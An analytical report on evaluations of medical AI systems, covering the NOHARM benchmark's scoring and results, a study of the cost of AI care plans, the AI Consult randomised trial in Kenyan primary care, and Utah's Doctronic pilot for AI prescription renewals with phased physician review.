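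Three physicians randomly sampled from 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024, and picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. To protect the patients, they changed ages, laboratory values and other incidental details in each case. Specialists from several institutions then reviewed the cases, and a case entered the test only if every reviewer approved both the case and its recommended answer. In 61% of cases, the review led to small changes in the recommendations or extra details in the case. The final set has ten cases in each of ten specialties, including allergy and lung disease.

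These steps make the reference answers more reliable, but they also make the test more clear-cut than clinical practice. Questions on which specialists disagree, like those Landon and colleagues chose, were unlikely to be included.

To make the variants, a language model proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item in the medical history. For each case, specialists chose ten that would change the presentation but not the right advice. This produced 1,000 variants, for a total of 1,100 test items including the original cases.

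Wu and colleagues then asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations, to build a list of what a doctor might plausibly do for each patient. After merging duplicates, they reduced 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action without seeing each other's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. If none of the eight models suggested an action, it is probably missing from the list, and recommending it neither raises nor lowers a system's score.

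### Scoring one case

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma. Five days after a dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, she had a severe reaction with blue skin, unstable blood pressure, a rash and violent shivering. She has recovered, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue treatment. Her doctor asks whether she can.

The raters judged each possible action on a nine-point scale, based on whether its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms. An error is more severe the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale.

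| Rating | Judgement | Error it can lead to | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe omission | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate omission | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild omission | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild commission | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate commission | 8 |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe commission | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Otherwise it drops one grade.

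GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, talking to the oncologist, referring the woman urgently to an allergist, taking baseline blood tests and telling her which symptoms meant she should go to an emergency department. The automated grader found no errors in that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, called it reasonable to try the drug again cautiously, and proposed giving it more slowly, after a steroid and antihistamines.

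The grader turns such answers into two scores, which use the weights in the table:

precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all recommended actions that match the list

recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions on the list

Errors of commission lower precision, and errors of omission lower recall. The main score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. A partly correct action, such as the correct drug at a different dose, gets half credit.

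An example with invented ratings shows how the weights affect the score. Suppose the list for this woman has four appropriate actions: withholding the drug (weight 24), referring her to an allergist (8), explaining the emergency symptoms (8) and ordering blood tests (1). It also has one dangerous action, giving the next dose (24). An answer that recommends the three lower-weighted appropriate actions but also recommends the next dose has a precision and recall of 17/41, so its F1 is 41%. With equal weights, its F1 would be 75%.

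The ratio of 1 to 8 to 24 has no clinical basis. Wu and colleagues tried a grid of weights and chose the lowest ones that kept the ranking of models stable. This is a sensible way to get a steady ranking, but it doesn't measure how much worse a severe error is for a patient than a milder one. The share of cases with a severe error doesn't depend on these weights, so it is easier to interpret.

Reading thousands of free-text answers by hand would take too long, so one language model extracts the actions from each answer and matches them to the list, and another reviews the matches. On 1,410 labels from three physicians, the grader agreed with the physicians at a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a separate proposal for automated harm scoring, cites a study by Nasser in which language models that judged answers had almost no agreement on absolute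 scores. NOHARM's grader only checks whether an answer contains a listed action, and physicians' ratings determine the harm, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Severe errors, mostly omissions

Among the 24 systems in the main analysis, potential for severe harm was present in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system was safer than inaction by this measure, though the worst system's rate was only a third lower.

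Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and recall was lower than precision for nearly every model. This is partly because the grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. A doctor who used the answer as a reminder would risk missing fewer of these actions than one who treated it as a complete plan.

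An adviser that recommends nothing makes every possible omission and no errors of commission, so its result shows that only 37 of the 100 cases can contain an action that all three raters thought it severely harmful to omit. If all the best system's severe errors were omissions, it failed in about three of those 37 cases, or 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 21%.

Every model scored lower on the variants, although the right advice had not changed. The clinical tools' scores fell less than the general-purpose models' did. Some of the decline may be due to chance, because Wu and colleagues plot each system's worst score as the number of variants grows. The worst of several scores tends to be lower than a single score even when the changes have no effect. Running the unaltered case the same number of times would show how much of the decline the changes caused.

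A prompt that asked for complete recommendations raised the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of the clinical tools, perhaps because the companies that made those tools had already given them similar instructions.

### Ranking the best systems

The lowest rate, 2.9%, is close to three failures in 100 cases, which would give a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 8.5%. The variants narrow this interval only a little because results from the same case are correlated. Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 responses carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Even with 183 independent responses, the interval's upper limit would be 6.5%.

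Suppose a rival system had severe errors in eight cases, including the same three. It would look almost three times as dangerous, but by McNemar's test, two equally good systems would have about a 6% chance of a split that uneven. A hospital could not conclude from 100 such cases that the first system was safer. NOHARM is good at finding much larger differences, such as 25 severe failures against three, which would be enough to conclude that one system was worse.

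The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among them, so any order within that group may be due to chance. Companies have still advertised their rankings. AMBOSS claims in *AI Mode* that its product ranked first among 31 systems on an earlier version of the test. Phull (2026) reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Phull also describes the test as having 1,100 clinical scenarios, although 1,000 of them are variants.

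The comparison between clinical and general-purpose systems is better supported, because the clinical tools as a group beat four of the strongest general-purpose models under every prompt. But according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, another 2026 study, published in *Nature Medicine*, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on every evaluation, including real queries that clinicians rated. The two studies used different tasks and product versions, so they don't settle which type of system a doctor should prefer.

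The way testers access a product may also affect its score. For most of NOHARM, software sent the cases to each system through a programming interface. When people typed a subset of the cases into the products by hand, as doctors do, the scores were lower wherever both results existed. The two rounds took place at slightly different times, which may account for some of the gap.

Wu and colleagues guarded more carefully against leaked test cases. They published 30% of the cases, kept 70% private, and deliberately trained two models on the public ones. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed this pattern. The private cases also protect the public ranking, ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, where developers can submit their own systems for automatic testing.

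### Doctors with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised crossover study, in which every doctor worked under each of the conditions being compared. The 101 participants were fully qualified American generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two under each condition:

- with internet search and medical references but no AI;
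- with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4;
- with any resource the doctor liked, including AI.

This produced 606 plans, 202 per condition. The same automated grader scored them against the same lists of actions. The order of the conditions varied between doctors so that practice or fatigue would not favour any one condition.

The plans cover all 100 cases, whereas the trial by Goh and colleagues had five. If the benefit of AI varied between cases with the same hypothetical standard deviation of 6 points as before, the choice of cases would add a standard error of 0.6 points.

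Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The gap was larger between plans for which doctors had used AI and plans for which they had not. That comparison is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more thorough anyway.

Only 72 of the 101 doctors ever sent the assistant a message, and they sent an average of 1.8 messages in the 222 cases where they used it. When doctors were free to use any resource, they named OpenEvidence in 45 of their 202 plans (22.3%), five more than all other outside chatbots combined (40 plans, or 19.8%). OpenEvidence (2026) promoted this result as a central finding of the study, while warning that the benchmark had not been peer reviewed.

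Doctors with AI help still scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason, based on the chat transcripts, is that GPT-5.4 often suggested actions the experts had rated appropriate, but the doctor left them out of the plan. This is the opposite of automation bias. The transcripts don't show whether the doctors disagreed with the suggestions, thought them too obvious to write down, or overlooked them.

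Doctors also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated how each doctor's plan would have scored if the doctor had added all of the assistant's recommendations. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' own plans and GPT-5.4's answers in those conversations.

That result depends on the doctor's list and the software's list omitting different things. If the doctor's list includes the emergency instructions and the software's includes the referral, the combined plan has both, and recall rises. Precision can fall, because the doctor also takes on the software's mistakes, but most models already scored higher on precision than on recall. No doctor wrote a combined plan. The calculation shows how much useful advice went unused, but a real doctor who accepted everything would also accept any dangerous suggestion.

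Having one model review or merge the answers of others also sometimes improved the scores, but only when a strong model produced the final answer. Teams of models from different companies scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher than models that reviewed their own work, presumably because different companies' models miss different things, as the doctors and GPT-5.4 did.

### Potential harm and expert opinion

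A severe error in NOHARM is an omission or a recommendation that three physicians judge could cause severe harm. No patient received the advice. A bad recommendation may not lead to injury, because usually a doctor could reject it, a pharmacist could query it, or the patient could come back when the symptoms get worse. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe this set of cases, not real clinical events. Only studies that follow patients, such as the AI Consult trial in Kenya, can measure how often those events occur.

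The 37% figure for the imaginary adviser that does nothing needs the same caution, because it assumes that nobody else acts either. A generalist who gets no reply from a specialist will usually do something. The figure is useful as a floor for the scale, but the doctors in the first condition of the crossover study are a better comparison for care without AI.

The reference answers are opinions, though careful ones. On the actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate, the three raters were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Most raters worked in academic medical centres, where specialists and scans are readily available, and may share habits that a rural doctor would question. Requiring all three to call an error severe at least prevents one unusually anxious rater from skewing the results.

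The test also gives each system a single written message, so the system can't ask about an allergy, look through old records or see a rash, as a specialist might before replying. Wu and colleagues added details to some cases to compensate, which may have helped both the software and the doctors.

### The cost of completeness

If most severe errors are omissions, a developer can improve a system's score by making it recommend additional actions, some of which will be unnecessary. The raters were told to ignore cost and consider only medical harm to the patient, so many wasteful actions fall in the uncertain band, where they carry little weight.

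In the melanoma example, suppose an answer includes all four appropriate actions and adds ten tests of uncertain value. Each test adds a third of a point to the denominator of precision, so precision falls to 41/44.3 and the F1 is still 96%. Leaving out the explanation of emergency symptoms, with no extra tests, would lower the F1 to 89%, so a developer who wanted a high score would include the tests. The scoring does penalise extra actions that the raters considered harmful, such as sending a patient with a simple bladder infection to an emergency department.

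Wu and colleagues deducted points for long answers and found that the ranking of the systems hardly changed. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't decide which system comes first. It doesn't show whether the systems recommend too much, since the ranking would stay the same if they all did.

A study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026 addresses that question. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes how Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a plan from the patient's presenting information, and the team priced its tests and referrals at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' documented plans. Systems built for medicine were no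 more restrained than general-purpose ones.

TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the average cost of plans from the 20 general-purpose systems ranged from $209 to $599 per visit. Tests accounted for $176 of the average AI plan and $71 of the average physician's plan. The physicians had ordered no tests at 66.5% of the visits, and the AI systems added tests, often standard blood panels, at 45% to 79% of those visits. Telling the systems to save money reduced the excess but did not remove it.

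Unnecessary tests can harm patients as well as cost money. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test so that 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A comprehensive metabolic panel, one of the tests the systems often added, reports 14 values. If these varied independently, about half of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result, and some would get further tests or treatment for a disease they did not have.

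The treating physicians' plans are an imperfect standard, as is NOHARM's expert panel. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines in recommending something the physician had left out, so part of the extra $217 would have bought care that the patient needed. The physicians had also examined the patients, and when they ordered nothing, they may have had reasons that they didn't record in the notes. The notes came from a public collection, so some of the systems may have been trained on them, although that should have made their plans more like the physicians'.

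The two findings are compatible because a system can recommend a routine blood panel for nearly everyone and still fail to tell a patient which symptoms are an emergency. The studies also used different patients. A generalist had already found each NOHARM case difficult enough to consult a specialist, while the cost study included many visits where the physician saw no need for any test. Long lists of recommendations are more likely to help the NOHARM patients than those in the cost study.

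Each measure misses problems that the other detects. An adviser that recommended nothing would have the worst possible omission record in NOHARM but the best possible result in the cost study, $0. Training a system on either score alone would make it worse on the other, so a hospital needs both measures for the same patients, preferably from its own clinics.

Aran and colleagues conclude that the clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order. The crossover study gives some idea of how well doctors do this. They dropped many suggestions that the experts had rated appropriate. Wu and colleagues did not report how often the doctors dropped suggestions of doubtful value. If they rejected those far more often than the useful ones, their editing saved patients from some unnecessary care, and their scores were lower partly as a result.

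## Routine clinics: the AI Consult trial in Kenya

A randomised trial in Kenya tracked patient outcomes, which NOHARM did not. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a treatment-decision system called AI Consult into its electronic medical record. Penda's attending clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

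### Green, yellow and red

The version of AI Consult that the trial tested ran in the background while the clinician filled in the record. Each time the clinician moved on from a completed important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software removed the patient's identity and sent everything entered so far to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. The prompt summarised local guidelines and gave examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

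| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician saw |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician could open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician could still leave the plan unchanged. The software checked what the clinician had already entered, so it mostly looked for errors and omissions. However, an alert about the notes or diagnosis could appear before the clinician had chosen a treatment.

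Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that timing mattered a great deal. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda also had to limit red alerts, because clinicians begin to ignore them when there are too many. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs but relaxed the rule for gaps in the medical history.

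### Two earlier studies of the tool

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's own staff checked 100 of its outputs and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%, 95% interval 6.5% to 9.3%). If the true rate were 7.8%, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful outputs only about three times in 10,000, so the two groups probably had different standards for harm.

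Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the 1,469 visits. Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final record in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), whereas the tool helped reduce a risk in only 118 of the 547 cases (22%) where the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, which would be a worrying form of automation bias. The comparison is not quite fair, because when the team re-examined the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes, and a clinician can "follow" such advice by leaving the notes unchanged.

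Penda gave the background version to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records from 5,666 of them. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The difference in treatment errors was about one fewer in every 14 visits.

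In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved, so Penda coached them and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them, the share stayed near 40%.

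The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the documentation rather than the care. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

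### Design and oversight of the trial

The trial began four days after the quality study ended and enrolled patients from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The trial's statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Each patient belonged to the group of the officer who treated them. Randomising individual patients would have required the same officer to switch the tool on and off between consultations, and what the officer learned from it would have carried over to control patients.

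The trial enrolled 9,691 patients across all 16 clinics. It excluded people who needed immediate emergency care or had come for a planned check-up. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients, after the team removed 90 it could not follow up and 254 whose exposure to the tool was in doubt.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group called patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event from a summary that concealed the group, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. The panel also graded the records of 2,000 visits and the advice in 1,000 red alerts.

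Amref Health Africa's ethics board approved the trial, and county and national authorities authorised it. Officers and patients gave written consent, and patients were told during the consent process that AI would assist their clinician. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its scope, so the ethics board and an independent safety monitoring board were the main external checks. Investigators had to report serious adverse events to both boards within 48 hours. The monitoring board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial.

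### Better records, similar outcomes

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for clinic and clinical officer. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
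| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Higher rating for diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Higher rating for clinical notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Higher rating for treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but the adjusted ratio favours AI Consult, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to come back, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the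 overall average, so the 14 results are not independent.

The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and its result excludes a benefit that large. Such a halving would give an odds ratio of about 0.49, which is outside the interval. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The evidence against a small increase in failures depends heavily on the adjustment. The raw rates alone give an interval from about four fewer failures per 1,000 patients to seven more, even before allowing for clustering by officer.

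The independent reviewers saw no apparent link between the tool and any of the 33 serious adverse events (27 admissions and six deaths). This is the basis for the claim in the paper's summary that AI Consult is safe. The discussion section adds the caveat that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. The interval for death or admission supports this caveat, because it includes both a 70% reduction in the odds and a near doubling. Even if the reviewers were right about every event, the upper limit for harm caused by the tool would be about one patient in 1,600 by the rule of three.

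The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with the improvement in clinicians' decisions. The results support that headline if the panel's ratings of written records measure decisions well, but the trial mainly tested whether fewer patients would have a treatment failure.

### How many patients a larger trial would need

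Suppose the true failure rates were exactly 2.2% and 2.0%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of patients needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term is about 7.85. With p₁ = 0.022 and p₂ = 0.020, the variances in the square brackets sum to 0.0411 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is about 80,700 per arm. n is so large because the squared difference is so small. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

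Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar outcomes. The trial's planners allowed for this with a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to an intra-cluster correlation of only 0.006 at about 90 patients per officer. Even this small correlation raises the required sample size by half, to about 121,000 patients per arm. At the trial's rate of enrolment, recruiting both arms would take nearly six years, and Penda would presumably have replaced the model by then.

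| Outcome and assumed change | Patients per arm | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 2.2% | 80,700 | 121,000 |
| Death or admission, 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 | 82,100 |
| Death, 0.06% to 0.045% | 366,000 | 549,000 |

The first row shows the effect the trial was planned to detect. The trial's target of 9,000 patients also allowed for 10% loss to follow-up, and is a little higher than this formula would require. The second row is close to the adjusted estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is right, the trial would have needed more than three times as many patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

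Detecting an effect on deaths or admissions takes a larger trial because these events are rarer, and the power to detect a given relative reduction depends mostly on the number of events. Detecting a one-quarter reduction takes about 380 events across both arms, whether they are treatment failures or deaths. The trial recorded 196 treatment failures, 31 patients with a death or admission in the main analysis, and six deaths overall. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

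### Kenyan doctors and models on written cases

In a separate study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared doctors with language models on written cases. They selected 507 scenarios from those written by 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties, stratified by 12 areas of care from child health to emergencies. The 51 participants were medical graduates, more than half with less than a year of experience. The five models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. None was the model behind AI Consult, and the researchers did not test a doctor and a model working together.

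Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who or what had written them. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Measure | Doctors' average | Range of the models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |

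With 507 scenarios, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the doctors and the models had different tasks. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their median answer was 100 words long. The models were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A doctor could lose points for leaving out something that any nurse would do. The length may also have shown the raters which answers came from a model. Agreement between raters ranged from none to moderate. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that the models would perform better in a clinic.

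The study shows that current models can write detailed and mostly appropriate advice about cases from Kenyan practice. In a clinic, that advice can help only if the clinician has missed something important, reads it and acts on it, and the change in care affects the patient's recovery.

### Why better decisions may not have improved outcomes

Many of the trial's patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Fever or infection was the most common type of diagnosis, recorded for 60% of patients, and 98% of the control group had no treatment failure. A clinician who decides against an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold has made a better decision, but the cold will clear up just as quickly either way.

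Some good decisions may make the measured outcome worse. In the quality study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicines they expect. The trial counted a failure only when the patient had unresolved symptoms or another clinical problem, which should limit this effect, but disappointed patients may still be more likely to return.

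Clinicians also usually did not follow the advice in full. The panel considered 918 of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. During the quality study, Penda had used coaching and comparisons with colleagues to get clinicians to respond to alerts. The trial added no incentives, so it better shows what happens when a clinic simply switches the tool on.

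The control group may have benefited from AI Consult too. All of Penda's clinicians could use the first version in 2024, and half had used the second in the months before the trial. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced one fell from 45% to 35%. Unless the trial's randomisation took the earlier groups into account, roughly half of the control officers who had been at Penda that spring would have just spent 11 weeks learning from the tool. This would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the benefit.

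Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefits of treating a chronic disease. Controlling high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes over years. But this could explain the result only if officers with AI Consult were finding or treating more chronic disease, and the trial found little evidence that they were. They made no more new diagnoses of high blood pressure than the control group and were no more likely to start treatment for it.

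The higher ratings may partly reflect better writing. The software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so a treatment plan could look more complete without the patient receiving different treatment. Measures closer to the treatment changed less. Antibiotic costs fell by an average of $0.15 per patient (interval $0.04 to $0.25), more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run, but correct antibiotic use did not clearly improve. Checking which medicines patients collected and which tests they had would help to show whether care improved or only the notes did, and would require far fewer patients than a trial that measured deaths.

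## Repeat prescriptions: Utah's pilot with physician review

Penda's clinical officers could overrule AI Consult because they made every treatment decision themselves. Utah and a company called Doctronic plan to reduce doctors' role in stages, until software renews prescriptions and doctors check only a sample afterwards. Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

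The pilot is legal in Utah because the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time while a company tests an AI product. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law also technically bars AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

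### What the software may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms. Despite the word "draft", the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It allows the software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an agreed list and a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

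The agreed list has 192 entries, while Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* now has 190. In it, Doctronic says it left out injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The remaining drugs vary widely in risk. They include vitamin D and melatonin, but also antidepressants, oral diabetes drugs, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

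### One request from start to finish

If a man in rural Utah takes apixaban to prevent a stroke and has no refills left, he starts by creating an account. The software displays a notice that he is dealing with generative AI, along with instructions for complaining to the state. He proves his identity through an outside verification company and photographs the label on his pill bottle. If the software can't read the label or match his name to it, it stops the process and gives him an email address for technical support.

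Otherwise, the software checks his prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the request goes to a physician. If the records match, the software confirms with him how he takes the drug and why. It then asks whether the drug is working, what side effects, symptoms and allergies he has, what else he takes, and whether he has been ill recently or had the blood tests he was due.

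The software then compares his answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the decision to a physician. It must escalate when his case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. He can also ask for a physician at any point. An approved renewal goes to his pharmacy labeled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The price was $4 at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

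His usual doctor gets no alert. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where a connected records system can retrieve it.

The weak point is that the man may leave something out. If he has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, his risk of bleeding has gone up, but ibuprofen bought without a prescription won't appear in a dispensing record. The software has to ask about it in a way that helps him remember.

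### Three phases of physician review

The agreement sets out how physician review will decrease.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, physicians would also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

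Sources disagree about the first row. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems says the figure is 250 patients, and the agreement supports that version in two places. The agreed list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so a count by class would require 2,250 reviews before release. The office's director can amend these terms in writing, but none of the changes the office proposed in May 2026 concerns this number.

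Sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires review of every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase. The state repeated in April that clinicians would review prescriptions soon after the software issues them.

The agreement lists measures of success for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It also does not provide for an ethics board or an independent safety monitoring board, both of which oversaw the Kenyan trial. Doctronic reports to the office every month, and the office can end the agreement at any time.

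The latest available account, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, was written about seven months after the partnership began. It reports that doctors were still reviewing the software's work, which puts the pilot in phase one. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service by then, or the office had kept phase one open beyond that number. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing, to 24 October 2026, and can be extended once by up to a year.

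### What the May results measure

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report the percentages, but neither gives the number of cases behind any of them. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The last column below shows what the percentages would mean for 1,000 requests.

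| Result | Published share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| Software escalated the request | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agreed with escalating | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician thought it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

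Without the counts, nobody can calculate a confidence interval for these shares. The interval for the 91% would be about 86% to 94% if there were 250 requests, and about 83% to 96% if there were 100.

The first physician approved 91% of the recommendations, and a second physician's review of the rest raised the total to 97%. In those cases, the first physician had wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, but the second usually thought the renewal was appropriate without it. This procedure can only increase the agreement rate, because a second physician never reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

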